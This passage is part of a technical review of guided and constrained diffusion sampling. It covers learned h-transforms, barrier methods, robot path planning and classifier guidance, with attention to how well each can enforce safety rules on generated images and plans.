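### Experiments with a learned h

Guo and colleagues tested both algorithms on a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, restricted to values above 3. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the samples and the target was 0.069 when they differentiated the learned h and 0.044 when they learned the gradient separately. Because the target has no probability below 3, these figures are also upper limits on the share of samples that violate the constraint. Guo and colleagues describe the match as close, although their significance tests reject an exact match with p-values below 10⁻⁴⁹. In two dimensions, with both coordinates restricted to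 values above 1, learning the gradient separately reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.35 to 0.08.

Another test used an exponential distribution with mean 1, restricted to values above 1. About 63% of unrestricted samples fall below 1, compared with about 9% of the guided samples. Guo and colleagues present this softness as useful because it makes the samples more realistic, but if the constraint were a safety rule, about 9% of samples would violate it. The softness also affected their hospital simulation, where the constraints were meant to represent a flu season with frequent arrivals and long treatments. Queues grew more slowly with the guided samples than with exactly restricted ones, so a planner who relied on the guided samples would underestimate the congestion.

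They also generated 64-day return histories for four stocks, conditioned on Tesla's log return over the last ten days being below −5%. The results show how far a learned h can be from the exact one. Among unguided histories that met the condition, an equally weighted portfolio lost 2.2% on average over the last five days. With a guidance scale of 1, which is correct for an exact h, the average loss was 0.01% when they differentiated the learned h and 0.36% when they learned the gradient separately. They chose scales of 5 and 2, respectively, which brought the losses to 1.3% and 1.1%. These figures do not give the share of histories that met the condition.

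In *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, Jaiswal and Farooque (2026) trained h on yes-or-no labels for images, and 95.5% to 99% of the generated images satisfied a rule with a base rate of 1.7%. These rates are much better than the bounds for rare conditions might suggest, but they are not guaranteed. Jaiswal and Farooque also point out that the gradient-penalty theory of *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* requires a likelihood bounded away from zero, which excludes hard constraints.

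### Errors outside the average

Even an exact h-transform enforces only the test that defines S. If that test is a classifier that accepts 5% of banned pictures and 95% of harmless ones, every output will pass it, but about one in 1,900 will still be banned, as in the running example.

The theorems about learned classifiers also depend on where the classifiers make errors. Sahu and colleagues average the divergence over noised samples from the prior, and the gradient error over noised samples that meet the condition. With exact guidance at a scale of 1, no region becomes more than 1/p(y) times as common as under the prior, so a classifier that is accurate under the prior remains fairly accurate along the guided path. Inexact gradients can lead the sampler to regions where the classifier had almost no training data. The bounds limit how often this happens but do not describe the affected samples.

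Guo and colleagues have the same problem, because they train on unguided runs but their bound requires accuracy on guided ones. They conjecture that a sufficiently flexible network would learn the gradient accurately at every point, so the difference between guided and unguided runs would not matter. This is a strong assumption for a rare constraint, since at a base rate of 1.7% only about one training run in 59 ends in the allowed set.

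*Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) addresses this mismatch in training. Its algorithm generates samples guided by the current classifier, adds them to the training set and retrains the classifier. It repeats this several times, so the training data covers the regions that guidance reaches for the prompts used in training.

An adversarial prompt can lead to pictures on which the classifier is much less accurate than it is on average. Suppose one training picture in 100,000 is banned and in an unusual style, and the classifier gives each of these only a 1% probability of being banned. Each contributes log 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence, but together they raise the average by only 0.000046. An attacker who finds a prompt for that style encounters the error every time.

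In a text-to-image model, each prompt defines its own prior and base rate. The theorem of Sahu and colleagues applies only if ε is at most p(y)/√2. The divergence must therefore be below about 0.00014 for a prompt with a base rate of 1.7%, and below 0.0000005 for one with a base rate of 0.1%. The operator would have to measure that divergence on noisy pictures from the attacker's prompt, which is rarely possible in advance.

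## Experiments in which the constraint is known exactly

When a condition depends on a computable quantity, such as a sum of pixel values or a path's distance from an obstacle, a formula can replace the classifier, as the mixture equation did in BASIS. The likelihood is then exact, so any failure comes from the sampler or the prior.

Some of these experiments add the gradient of a likelihood or penalty to try to sample from the posterior. Others move the sample just as far as the constraint requires. Projection replaces the sample with the nearest point that satisfies the constraint, while barrier methods make a small correction at each step. These methods can guarantee that the constraint holds, but their outputs don't necessarily follow the posterior.

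### Reconstruction from measurements

Compressed sensing recovers a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling*, study random linear measurements with Gaussian noise. They prove that, for any prior, posterior sampling needs only a logarithmic factor more measurements than the best possible method to recover the signal to within the noise level. The guarantee still holds if the prior is slightly wrong, as long as its Wasserstein distance from the true distribution is small compared with the noise.

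The simplest example is a prior made of two small balls that are far apart. Random measurements nearly always tell the balls apart, so the chance of reconstructing a point in the wrong ball falls exponentially with the number of measurements, m. A safety rule provides much less information, because almost every picture satisfies "contains none of the banned content".

The theorem assumes exact posterior samples, which Jalal and colleagues approximated in their experiments with annealed Langevin sampling on 256 × 256 portraits. They compared this with finding the single most probable picture and with Deep Decoder, which fits an untrained network to the measurements. Langevin sampling gave accurate and more varied reconstructions. In a separate test with Glow as the prior, they removed the hair and background from a portrait. Searching for the most probable picture returned the same washed-out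 image every time, while the Langevin samples differed from one another.

Lawry Aguila and colleagues apply decoupled annealing to 3D brain scans, with a model of the scanner as the likelihood:

y = b ⊙ (Ax) + noise

Here A aligns the image with the scan, blurs it across slices and lowers its resolution. The factor b is a smooth brightness distortion that multiplies each point of the image. The prior comes from 1 mm scans of healthy brains, so the method needs no pairs of degraded and clean scans. It reportedly outperforms existing methods on research and clinical data.

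Even this formula contains guesses. Lawry Aguila and colleagues assume a Gaussian slice profile, infer the gap between slices from the file's metadata, and estimate b together with the image. To fill in a diseased region, they apply the likelihood only to the healthy part of the scan and use the prior for the rest, so a perfect fit to the measurements is no evidence that the filled-in tissue is right.

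### Crystal structures with a prescribed geometry

de Lambilly and colleagues steered MatterGen toward geometric targets that a short formula can check. One target was a volume of 7.0 cubic ångströms per atom in boron. Others set the average number of phosphorus atoms around each copper atom in compounds of copper, silicon and phosphorus. The baseline was the same model without guidance.

Guidance raised the share of hits for every target, but each guided structure took about 4.6 times as much computation as an unguided one. The table compares 1,000 guided structures with the 4,600 unguided ones that the same computation would produce. A usable structure is a hit that is not a duplicate, does not appear in the reference databases, and has a predicted energy within 0.2 electronvolts per atom of the most stable known alternatives.

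| Target | Hit rate, unguided | Hit rate, guided | Hits at equal cost, unguided / guided | Usable at equal cost, unguided / guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron, 7.0 ± 0.25 Å³ per atom | 20% | 60% | 920 / 600 | – |
| 3 phosphorus neighbors | 13.8% | 43.1% | 635 / 431 | 267 / 38 |
| 4 phosphorus neighbors | 40.4% | 45.9% | 1,858 / 459 | 548 / 163 |
| 6 phosphorus neighbors | 1.6% | 5.9% | 74 / 59 | 13 / 0 |

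The unguided totals for usable structures are slightly too high because larger batches contain more duplicates, but generating without guidance and discarding the misses would still have produced more usable structures with the same compute for all four targets. When a guided sample takes as much compute as 4.6 unguided ones, guidance cannot produce more hits than rejection if the base rate exceeds 1/4.6, or about 22%. The base rate for a safety rule that 99% of outputs already meet is far above that limit.

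The share of hits that were usable also shows that the guided runs did not sample the posterior. For the target of three neighbors, about 42% of the unguided hits were usable, compared with 9% of the guided ones. Posterior sampling would have kept these shares roughly equal, because it only reweights what the model already produces. For four neighbors, a common arrangement in this system, the share rose slightly with guidance, from 30% to 36%.

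De Lambilly and colleagues suggest that guidance finds geometries that satisfy the formula but lack the surrounding structure that would make them stable. They computed the energies without first letting the atoms settle, which might have penalized guided structures unfairly. But when they let a sample of structures settle, the energies of about 96% changed by less than 0.01 electronvolts per atom, and those of guided structures changed no more than those of unguided ones.

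### Steering a robot policy toward a sketch

A robot policy can also be a diffusion model that generates paths instead of pictures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, let a user sketch the desired path and steered a frozen policy with the gradient of the distance to the sketch. This distance does not depend on where the walls are. The policy had learned to avoid walls from collision-free examples, so new collisions would mean that steering had pushed the samples away from the prior.

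One study compared ordinary guidance, which takes one step per noise level, with a form of annealed Langevin sampling that makes four updates at each level and adds fresh noise between them. In a simulated maze, the unsteered policy's paths were 0.28 from the sketch on average, and 1% of them hit a wall. Ordinary guidance reduced the distance to 0.18 but raised the collision rate to 6%. Four updates per level reduced the distance to 0.12 with a collision rate of 1%. The two versions used different guidance scales, so the extra updates may not explain the whole difference.

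Generating 32 unsteered paths and keeping the closest one gave a distance of 0.16, also with 1% collisions. This method works only if the batch contains a suitable path.

In a block-stacking simulation with ordinary guidance, the robot chose the intended block in 86% of trials but completed a successful pick or placement in only 15% of all trials. When Wang and colleagues switched guidance off for the last half of the noise levels, the robot still chose the intended block in 83% of trials and succeeded in 84%. Sampling from the prior alone in the late steps apparently corrected the path.

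The final test used a real robot in a toy kitchen. The unsteered policy completed the intended task 34% of the time, ordinary guidance 32%, and repeated updates 55%. But repeated updates lowered the rate at which the robot completed any task, intended or not, from 90% to 73%. They also take about four times as many network evaluations, and Wang and colleagues list the computation needed for sampling as a limitation.

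### How a barrier keeps the sample inside

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* replaces the likelihood gradient with a rule about where each step may land. The rule uses a barrier function h, which is zero or positive exactly when x complies. For a pixel that must have a certain color, h can be a tolerance minus the squared distance from that color. The method works as follows:

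1. Draw the starting noise. It almost certainly breaks the rule, so widen the safe set until it contains the noise. This means adding a slack ε to h, with ε slightly larger than the initial violation.
2. Choose a schedule that lowers ε to zero by the end of the run.
3. At each step, draw the random noise first and compute where the unguided sampler would land.
4. If h + ε at that point would be less than a fixed fraction of its current value, add the smallest correction that prevents this. Otherwise, leave the step alone.

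Suppose x must be at least 0, sampling starts at −2, and the slack falls evenly over ten steps. In the loosest version, the fraction in step 4 is zero, so x only has to stay inside the widened set. After one step, the boundary is at −1.8. A step that would land at −1.9 gets a correction of 0.1, and one that would land at −1.5 gets none. The boundary reaches 0 by the last step.

The proof is by induction. The quantity h + ε starts nonnegative, and each step keeps it nonnegative. At the end ε is zero, so h is nonnegative and the output satisfies the constraint. This holds for every draw of the noise and for safe sets of any shape, however poor the pretrained model is. The earlier argument that a bounded push cannot rule out violations does not apply here, because the correction grows with the noise it must cancel.

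The theorem assumes that the condition in step 4 holds exactly at every step. The published algorithm enforces only a linear approximation of it, which has a simple closed-form solution. For the color rule, the approximation always errs on the unsafe side, because the true value of h is below the predicted value by an amount equal to the squared length of the pixel's step. In one image experiment with a tolerance of 0.005, the largest error in a single step was between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on the schedule. The 5.8 came from a schedule that tightens the set mostly at high noise.

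In another experiment, the exact condition cannot have held throughout. Under the settings used, h + ε starts at 0.1 and can fall by at most 0.5% in each of 100 steps, so it would have to end above 0.06. But the tolerance limits h to 0.001. The paper reports that every final sample complied in all its experiments, which is good evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem does not explain this result.

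### What the smallest correction does to the distribution

A sampler with a single step that adds standard Gaussian noise to 0 puts half of its samples below 0. If x must be at least 0, the smallest correction moves each of those samples to exactly 0. Samples from the posterior would instead all be spread over the positive numbers.

The paper also bounds the KL divergence between the corrected and original distributions by the sum of the squared corrections, each divided by the variance of the sampler's noise. This suggests that early corrections change the distribution least. But the bound fails in this example, where it gives 1/4 and the true divergence is infinite, because the original sampler lands on exactly 0 with probability zero. The proof treats the two distributions as Gaussians that differ only in their means, but the correction depends on the noise, so it also changes the distribution's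 shape. Correcting early may still be good advice, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Results with barriers and projection

In one image experiment, a 50 × 70 pixel patch of a generated bedroom had to match a given picture of a window. The patch matched even with 50 sampling steps, although the rest of the room looked better with 200. Outside the patch, the Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell by 10%, from 7.35 to about 6.6. According to the paper, this is because the rooms all share the same window, and fewer rooms go with it. Finding the corrections added about 13% to the sampling time.

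Switching the corrections off early shows when they are needed. With time running from 1 to 0, stopping them at 0.05 made no visible difference. Stopping at 0.3 lost the fine lines in the window, and stopping at 0.6 lost the view through it. Early corrections set the layout, but meeting the constraint exactly depends on corrections at low noise.

The paper compares its barrier method with the projection scheme of *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* on a rule that darkens the lower third of the picture. Both satisfied the rule, but projection produced something like a strip of black tape across the room, while the barrier method produced dark furniture. This comparison relies on example pictures and does not measure quality.

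Barriers also kept a robot arm's movements smooth while it pushed a block. Over 100 episodes, the unguided policy broke the smoothness limit 14 times per episode on average, and the corrected policy never did. Both had a mean reward of 0.92. The time to generate a plan rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

The method failed with Stable Diffusion, which generates a compressed code and then decodes it into a picture. The window patch came out blurred and off-color. The paper attributes this to the decoder not being invertible, but h was evaluated on the decoded picture, so any code that met the condition would have produced a picture that complied. More likely, the linear approximation was too crude for a deep decoder, or no code produced a close enough match. Many image services use such models, so even an exact rule about pixels may be hard to enforce on them.

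### Robot paths around obstacles

Barriers can also leave a jump in the finished path that no robot could follow. This happens when each waypoint must stay out of an obstacle while the path is still mostly noise, because some waypoints get stuck against the obstacle's edge while their neighbors move on. *SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) avoids this by first generating a complete path without the barrier, usually in one large step. A correction phase then starts from this path, applies the barrier, and gradually reduces the model's own motion to zero.

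They prove, for continuous time, that every waypoint enters the safe set by a computable deadline and then stays there. The theorem does not cover the path between waypoints. Their main test used a maze with two added obstacles and 100 trials per method. In the table, a margin of 0 is the edge of an obstacle and −1 is its center. For barrier methods that apply from the start, the table shows the variants that relax the condition early in the run.

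| Method | Worst margin, obstacles 1 / 2 | Broken paths | Task score | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided diffusion | −0.825 / −0.784 | 0% | 1.57 | 3.7 ms |
| Gradient guidance | −0.996 / −0.999 | 100% | 0.51 | 19.1 ms |
| Barrier from the start, diffusion | 0.010 / 0.010 | 72% | 1.44 | 4.7 ms |
| Barrier from the start, flow model | 0.010 / 0.010 | 12% | 1.40 | 4.7 ms |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0% | 1.63 | 4.7 ms |

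The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same trained model. Predicting first removed the broken paths and raised the score. The result for gradient guidance is weaker evidence, because it did worse than no guidance, which may be due to poor settings, and because a worst margin does not show how many paths hit an obstacle.

Yang and colleagues also report that a run with four correction steps took 0.023 seconds, about 50 times faster than the diffusion planner with a barrier. The time per step is the same, so the speedup comes from taking about 5 steps instead of 256. On two simulated walking robots and a block-stacking task, SafeFlowMatcher stayed safe and scored higher than the two methods that apply the barrier from the start.

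*Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Generation with Execution* generates the path in the order the robot moves and certifies only the robot's next step. It describes repeated projection of noisy paths as computationally intensive and a source of distribution shift.

The smallest correction at each step can also be shortsighted, because it lets a path run along the edge of an obstacle. Liu, Zhang and You (2026), in *AegisFlow*, choose the corrections u for the whole run together, by minimizing

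∫ [(λ/2)‖u‖² + β B(x)] dt + final loss

The barrier B becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set, so a path that touches the edge receives an infinite penalty if B rises steeply enough. Finite penalties, by contrast, leave some violations in the target. The algorithm approximates the best corrections by repeating the whole run (15 times in the maze) and adjusting the corrections after each pass.

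In the maze, AegisFlow kept margins of 0.049 and 0.071, compared with 0.020 and 0.041 for SafeFlowMatcher in the same evaluation. Their scores were almost equal, at 1.635 and 1.632, but AegisFlow took 44 seconds per path instead of 4. In a robot-arm task with new forbidden regions, 98% of AegisFlow's runs reached the goal without a violation, compared with 22% for the unguided flow model. An existing planner that uses projection also reached 98%, but its robot took about 10% more steps.

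The remaining 2% shows the difference between the formula and the algorithm. Liu and colleagues note that their safety theorem covers the exact minimizer, not the approximation they compute. They suggest adding a smallest-correction controller as a safeguard.

### What a formula provides that a classifier does not

A constraint written as a formula has no training data, so no input is off-distribution for it. The squared distance between a pixel and its required color is as valid for pure noise as for a finished picture, so a barrier can start working at the first step. Even if the sampler is unreliable, a planner can also reliably check a path before the robot moves by computing its distance from every known obstacle, and reject the path if it comes too close.

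In a face-editing test, Liu and colleagues used a learned barrier based on ArcFace, a network that measures how similar two faces are. Average similarity to the original was 0.90, versus 0.73 for a comparable method without a barrier. But the barrier constrains only the ArcFace score, so a person might still judge the edited face to be someone else.

The tightening barrier was also tested on harmful content, with content classifiers and CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, serving as the barrier function h. Several of these attempts failed because the networks sometimes gave unsafe pictures high scores, so h was already positive and the filter did not intervene.

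## Experiments with weak and off-distribution classifiers

A trained classifier is reliable only on inputs like its training data, but guidance applies it to images at every noise level. Experiments between 2022 and 2024 showed that classifiers trained on clean images could not classify noisy ones, that their gradients could raise the classifier's score without changing what the image showed, and that large guidance scales pushed samples away from the data even when the classifier was good. Later methods have reduced all three problems, and by late 2026 guidance with a small classifier could make samples follow simple rules well.

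### Classifiers that cannot read noisy pictures

In *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models*, Go, Lee and colleagues (2022) guided an unconditional ImageNet model with ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on clean pictures. On noisy samples, the classifier spread its probability over many classes, and its confidence in the requested class did not rise during sampling. Its gradients carried so little information that the pictures were hardly better than unguided ones.

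They then fine-tuned five copies of the classifier, each on one fifth of the noise levels. The table gives the FID of the resulting pictures.

| Guiding classifier | FID, 25 steps | FID, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.24 | 28.97 |
| Trained on clean pictures | 38.74 | 29.03 |
| One network for all noise levels | 30.42 | 38.15 |
| Five experts, no labeled data | 29.65 | 22.70 |
| Ten experts, no labeled data | 27.86 | 21.00 |
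| Five experts, labeled data | 19.98 | 16.37 |

When the target was a husky, the expert for the noisiest images produced a dog-like outline without detail, and the expert for the cleanest images produced fur but no dog. Only one expert runs at each step, so using five takes no longer than using one.

The poor result for a single network is surprising because Dhariwal and Nichol had already guided successfully with one noise-trained classifier. Part of the difference probably comes from how Go and colleagues trained their classifier.

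For an operator who has only the model and a clean classifier, the relevant experts are those trained without labeled data. Go and colleagues trained these on 500,000 generated pictures that the clean classifier had scored, training only small additions to the classifier. This gave much of the benefit but not all of it. The method also guided GLIDE, a more general image model, to produce recognizable objects in cartoon style, although ResNet50's training data contained no cartoons. This is encouraging for off-distribution use, but the evidence consists of example pictures.

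### Stabilizing a clean classifier

Applying the clean classifier to the clean estimate requires no training. Go and colleagues found that this did not help either, with an FID of 28.81 at 250 steps. However, they used the same guidance scale for all variants, and it may have been too low for this one.

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, examined the problem more closely on small images of faces. A classifier trained on clean faces to detect the attribute "female" fell to random guessing before the 100th of 400 noise levels. Its accuracy stayed high on estimates of the clean images, but its gradients were still unstable, changing much more between neighboring noise levels than those of a noise-trained classifier.

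Their remedy is to average the gradients over the run:

νₙ = 0.99 νₙ₋₁ + 0.01 gₙ

Here gₙ is the gradient at step n, and the sampler adds νₙ in its place. Averaging cancels components that change sign from step to step and lets persistent ones build up. The average starts at zero, so a constant gradient would reach only 10% of its full strength after 10 steps and 63% after 100. Vaeth and colleagues kept this delay because the earliest gradients are the least reliable.

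With neither the clean estimate nor averaging, guidance pushed the samples so far that none of the resulting pictures were usable. With the clean estimate alone, a high guidance scale produced samples that the classifier assigned to the target class, and adding averaging improved their quality. On the faces, the combination reached an FID of 13.9 against real pictures of the target class, better than the noise-trained classifier.

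In a second test, the model drew one of three kinds of ball and the target was a baseball. The share of pictures that the classifier accepted rose from 29.63% to 91.05%, and the FID against real baseball pictures fell from 155.2 to 18.5. The method also worked with another group's 256 × 256 pixel face model, where the classifier accepted more than 99% of 1,024 pictures.

### Gradients that raise the score without changing the content

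An adversarial example is an image with a small, often invisible alteration that makes a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the classifier's gradient. Guidance also follows the classifier's gradient, so a guided sampler can end up producing adversarial examples for its own classifier.

When Shen et al. used a ResNet-50 trained on clean images to steer an ImageNet model toward the class "indigo bird", the classifier's loss fell to a low level in a failed run as well as in a successful one. They also followed the gradients of the clean classifier and a noise-trained one for 1,000 steps each, starting from a random background and without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier's gradients produced something that resembled the target bird, while the clean classifier's produced an unrecognizable pattern.

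Part of the explanation is that noise smooths a classifier. If its loss ℓ never exceeds C in absolute value, then averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives

∇E[ℓ(x + σε)] = E[ℓ(x + σε) ε] / σ

and the length of this gradient is at most about 0.8 C/σ, however jagged ℓ is. The limit is 0.8C at σ = 1 but 80C at σ = 0.01, so the protection fades as the picture becomes clean. It also applies to the exact average. A trained network only approximates that average, and as the theorem on smoothness showed, a good approximation can still have bad gradients.

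Averaging a clean classifier over many noisy copies of the picture would have the same effect, but Shen et al. argue that pictures have too many dimensions for this to be practical. They instead average over about ten random shifts, resizings, color changes and cutouts. The target's color and shape then appeared in the accumulated gradients. They concede that no training-free method can fully eliminate adversarial gradients.

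Training can address the gradients directly. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite an earlier proof that ordinary training does not constrain a classifier's gradients. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Add noise to a labeled training picture.
2. Alter it along the classifier's gradient to cause a mistake, in at most seven small steps, and stop as soon as the classifier is wrong.
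3. Train the classifier to give the altered picture its original label.

Adversarial training makes the classifier's loss depend on its input gradients, because they determine the attack. With a class-conditional generator on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, the FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images and 2.85 with the adversarially trained one.

That gain is small, so the opinion survey is more informative. For each of 200 pairs of pictures, people chose the one that looked more realistic and fit the label better. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. Kawar and colleagues used each classifier's best guidance scale, 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one, so stronger guidance may account for some of the preference. The robust classifier's best scale is itself a good sign, since 1 is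 the correct scale for an exact gradient.

### Guidance scales that push samples off the data

Operators may be tempted to raise the guidance scale when the classifier is weak. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove that a large scale distorts the sampled distribution even when the classifier is perfect. In their simplest case, two classes occupy separate intervals on either side of zero, and samples are guided toward the class on the right. Membership in the right interval is a hard constraint, so the scale should not change the target distribution. Yet as the scale grows, nearly all guided samples end up near the edge of that interval farthest from the other class.

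On the way there, a sample goes past the edge of the interval and then returns. The score network has seen almost no training data outside the interval, and an error there can prevent the return. Chidambaram and colleagues construct examples in which, for any nonzero average score error, a large enough scale leaves almost every sample outside the data. Making the network more accurate hardly helps in these examples, because the scale at which sampling fails grows like √(log log(1/ε)), where ε is the mean squared error of the scores. Ignoring constants and slower factors, reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² raises that scale by only about 30%.

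The construction is a worst case, so they also tested ImageNet images with the models that Dhariwal and Nichol released. They measured how far pixel values strayed outside the valid range before clipping. With 25 sampling steps, 5 was the largest guidance scale they tested that kept all values in range, and it gave the best-looking images. Larger scales added visual artifacts.

This check takes almost no work, but it can only reveal gross errors, because an image can have valid pixel values and still show nothing recognizable. A scale of 5 is not a general limit, since Dhariwal and Nichol got a much better FID at a scale of 10 than at 1.

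### A small network trained on yes-or-no labels

Jaiswal and Farooque combine several of these lessons. They assume that the only available test is a program that accepts or rejects a finished sample, with no gradient. To guide a model with it, they train a small extra network, which they call a head, as follows:

1. Run the test on real training data and store a label of 1 or 0 for each sample.
2. Add noise at a random level.
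3. Train the head to predict the label from the noisy sample and the noise level, under squared error.

The best possible prediction is again the h of the Doob h-transform. The test never runs during sampling. For CIFAR-10, a head with about 676,000 parameters took about seven minutes to train and made sampling about 5% slower.

Four of the rules concern simple pixel statistics, such as whether more than 5% of the pixels are clearly red or whether the top half is brighter than the bottom half. The unguided model satisfied them 16.5% to 31.3% of the time, and guidance at a scale of 5 raised this to between 95.9% and 100%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same noisy pictures did about as well. Theory predicts this because both estimate the same probability.

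Rules about what a picture shows were harder. Even at a scale of 15, the share of cats rose only from 14.2% to 71.5%, and the share of ships from 7.2% to 87.5%. A content rule is more like these two rules than like a rule about the number of red pixels.

Results also vary between heads that differ only in their random starting point. On handwritten digits, samples steered with three such heads satisfied the condition 82.2%, 88.2% and 89.8% of the time. An operator would therefore have to test the particular head in use, since results for the method in general could be several percentage points off.

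In a further test, cutting the number of sampling steps from 1,000 to 100 made the classifier off-distribution without any attacker. The share of unguided pictures that met the red-pixel rule rose from 31.5% to 46.0%, because the coarser sampler produces a different mix of pictures. The head's average calibration error (the gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies) rose from 0.051 to 0.155 on the sampler's own pictures. It stayed at 0.049 on noisy real pictures, so a test on real data would have missed the problem. With guidance, 99.5% of pictures still met the rule, but a fast sampler could do more harm when the rule is harder to recognize.

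### What equal step sizes cost

Many guidance programs rescale each gradient to a fixed length for stability. Shen et al. go further with a second technique, the Polyak step size, which divides the gradient by its squared length and so makes the step longer when the gradient is shorter. Jaiswal and Farooque argue that the length carries information, because

∇ log h = ∇h / h

Suppose two noisy pictures have a 10% and a 90% chance of meeting the rule, and h is equally steep at both. The first should get nine times the push of the second. If the total push is 10 units, the correct split is 9 and 1, but rescaling makes it 5 and 5, so the picture that is likely to fail gets little more than half the push it should.

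To measure the effect, they made the step sizes equal across samples while keeping the direction of every gradient and the average step size at each noise level. At a guidance scale of 2, satisfaction of the red-pixel rule fell from 99.0% to 80.6%, and of the brightness rule from 99.7% to 82.5%. Across three separately trained classifiers, the drop was between 17.0 and 18.5 points, with almost no change in FID. Making the step sizes proportional to 1/h again, with the same average, recovered 35% to 69% of the drop. The effect had the same direction in 26 further set-ups, but its size ranged from 1.1 to 22.4 points and was small for cats and molecules.

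Using different step sizes for different samples helps only if the classifier correctly identifies which samples are failing, because a banned image misclassified as harmless gets only a small step.

Full normalization also reduces variety by changing how guidance is distributed over the run. At the highest noise level, the average red-pixel step was 0.09 per unit of guidance scale without normalization and 1.0 with it. The classifier is not useful at that noise level, where its accuracy was 72.5%, slightly worse than always answering "no". Normalized guidance is therefore strongest when the gradient is least informative, and the layout of the picture is largely fixed by the time the classifier can recognize anything.

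The table compares the two rules for the same classifiers at a guidance scale of 5. FID is measured against real pictures that satisfy the rule.

| Rule | Satisfied, unguided | Satisfied, ordinary / normalized | FID, ordinary / normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red pixels | 31.3% | 100% / 100% | 62.8 / 187.0 |
| Brighter top half | 23.1% | 100% / 100% | 43.4 / 81.4 |
| Many edges | 16.5% | 99.7% / 100% | 52.5 / 96.9 |
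| Low saturation | 16.8% | 99.5% / 100% | 48.6 / 101.6 |

The satisfaction rates do not reflect the damage to the pictures. Under the normalized red-pixel rule, most of the example pictures show a small object in a red field.

Much of this collapse comes from the choice of scale, because normalization makes the push at a scale of 5 far larger. At a scale of 1, the normalized classifier satisfied the red-pixel rule 95.1% of the time, with an FID of 61.7. The head without normalization, at a scale of 2, satisfied it 97.7% of the time, with an FID of 50.6. Guidance without normalization is still better, but by much less than in the table.

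### Rare rules, molecules and Stable Diffusion

Guidance showed its clearest gain over rejection sampling on a stricter red-pixel rule that only 1.7% of unguided pictures met. Rejection sampling needed about 19 seconds of computing for each picture that passed, and guidance at a scale of 2 needed about 0.35 seconds, which is 53 to 55 times less. Because this estimate rests on 2,000 unguided pictures, Jaiswal and Farooque give a range of 38 to 77. With the time to train the head included, guidance uses less computing than rejection sampling after roughly 25 pictures. For rules that 30.8% and 22.5% of unguided pictures met, guidance reduced computing time by factors of 3.0 and 4.2.

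In the crystal experiments, rejection did better than guidance because guidance made each sample take 4.6 times as much compute. A small head avoids nearly all of that extra compute. But 1.0% of the pictures made with one head and 4.5% of those made with another still broke the strict rule, so anyone who needs every picture to comply would have to check them at the end.

The molecular test used GDSS, a diffusion model for small molecules, and a filter on weight and hydrogen bonding modeled on a common rule of thumb for drugs. Guidance raised the pass rate from 54.3% to 96.8% but lowered the share of distinct molecules from 98.0% to 83.2%. The saving is modest because rejection sampling from the unguided model needs fewer than two draws per success. A different sampler for the same model passes 66.9% without guidance. More usefully, separately trained heads can be combined. Adding the gradients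 of this head and one for ring structures raised the share of molecules that met both conditions from 39.6% to 78.3%.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, is closest to what an image service would run. The rule required the picture to be almost gray. Guidance with a head trained on 30,000 labeled photographs raised the satisfaction rate from 7.2% to 60.0%. Choosing the best of five candidates at every step reached only 9.0% and took 16 times as long. Rejection would need about 14 pictures per success, so guidance still used less than a sixth of the compute.

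Even so, 40% of the guided pictures failed a test that only requires computing one average. The head had classified noisy photographs well, with 98.4% accuracy at low noise. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion was also using classifier-free guidance to follow a text prompt, so its unfinished pictures may differ from noisy photographs.

Normalization did not hurt here, since the normalized classifier peaked at 65.1% when its scale was tuned separately, above the head's best result. It fell to 24.7% when the scale was too high. Jaiswal and Farooque therefore limit their claim about equal steps to CIFAR-10 and molecules.

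### Who judges success

Guidance raises the guiding classifier's score, so a high final score is weak evidence that the content has changed. Suppose a steered model produces 1,000 pictures, and 20 of them show banned content in a style the classifier does not recognize. The satisfaction rate measured with the classifier is 100%, but the true rate is 98%. Stronger guidance cannot be used to detect these 20 failures, and it may add adversarial pictures to them.

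Vaeth and colleagues measured their accuracies of 91.05% and over 99% with the guiding classifier itself. The large fall in FID against real baseball pictures shows that the objects did change to baseballs. The result for faces is less clear, because Vaeth and colleagues describe male faces as slightly altered toward features the classifier classifies as female, and a person might not agree with the new label.

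Go and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring realism and variety, but these measures don't show whether a picture matches the requested class. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on pixel ranges and their own inspection of the pictures.

Scoring images with a different network from the one that guided them helps, but the two networks may share mistakes. In a test with text prompts, Shen et al. guided with one version of CLIP and scored the results with a larger one to avoid rewarding adversarial images. Their method scored 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best alternative. None of the methods they tested could follow words such as "below", which they attribute to a limitation of CLIP, and a scoring network from the same family is unlikely to detect such errors. Kawar et al. repeat a related warning that classifier guidance may act as an attack on the network used to compute FID, which would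 improve the score without improving the images. That objection does not apply to their survey of human raters.

For the pixel and molecular rules, Jaiswal and Farooque score finished samples with the exact program that produced the labels, so the head plays no part in the scoring. For cats, ships and digits, they use a separate classifier trained on the same data set as the head. In one comparison on digits, picking the best of five candidates at each step reached 100.0%, against 95.1% for the head, but the same classifier seems to have picked the candidates and judged the results.

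## Safety benchmarks for image generation

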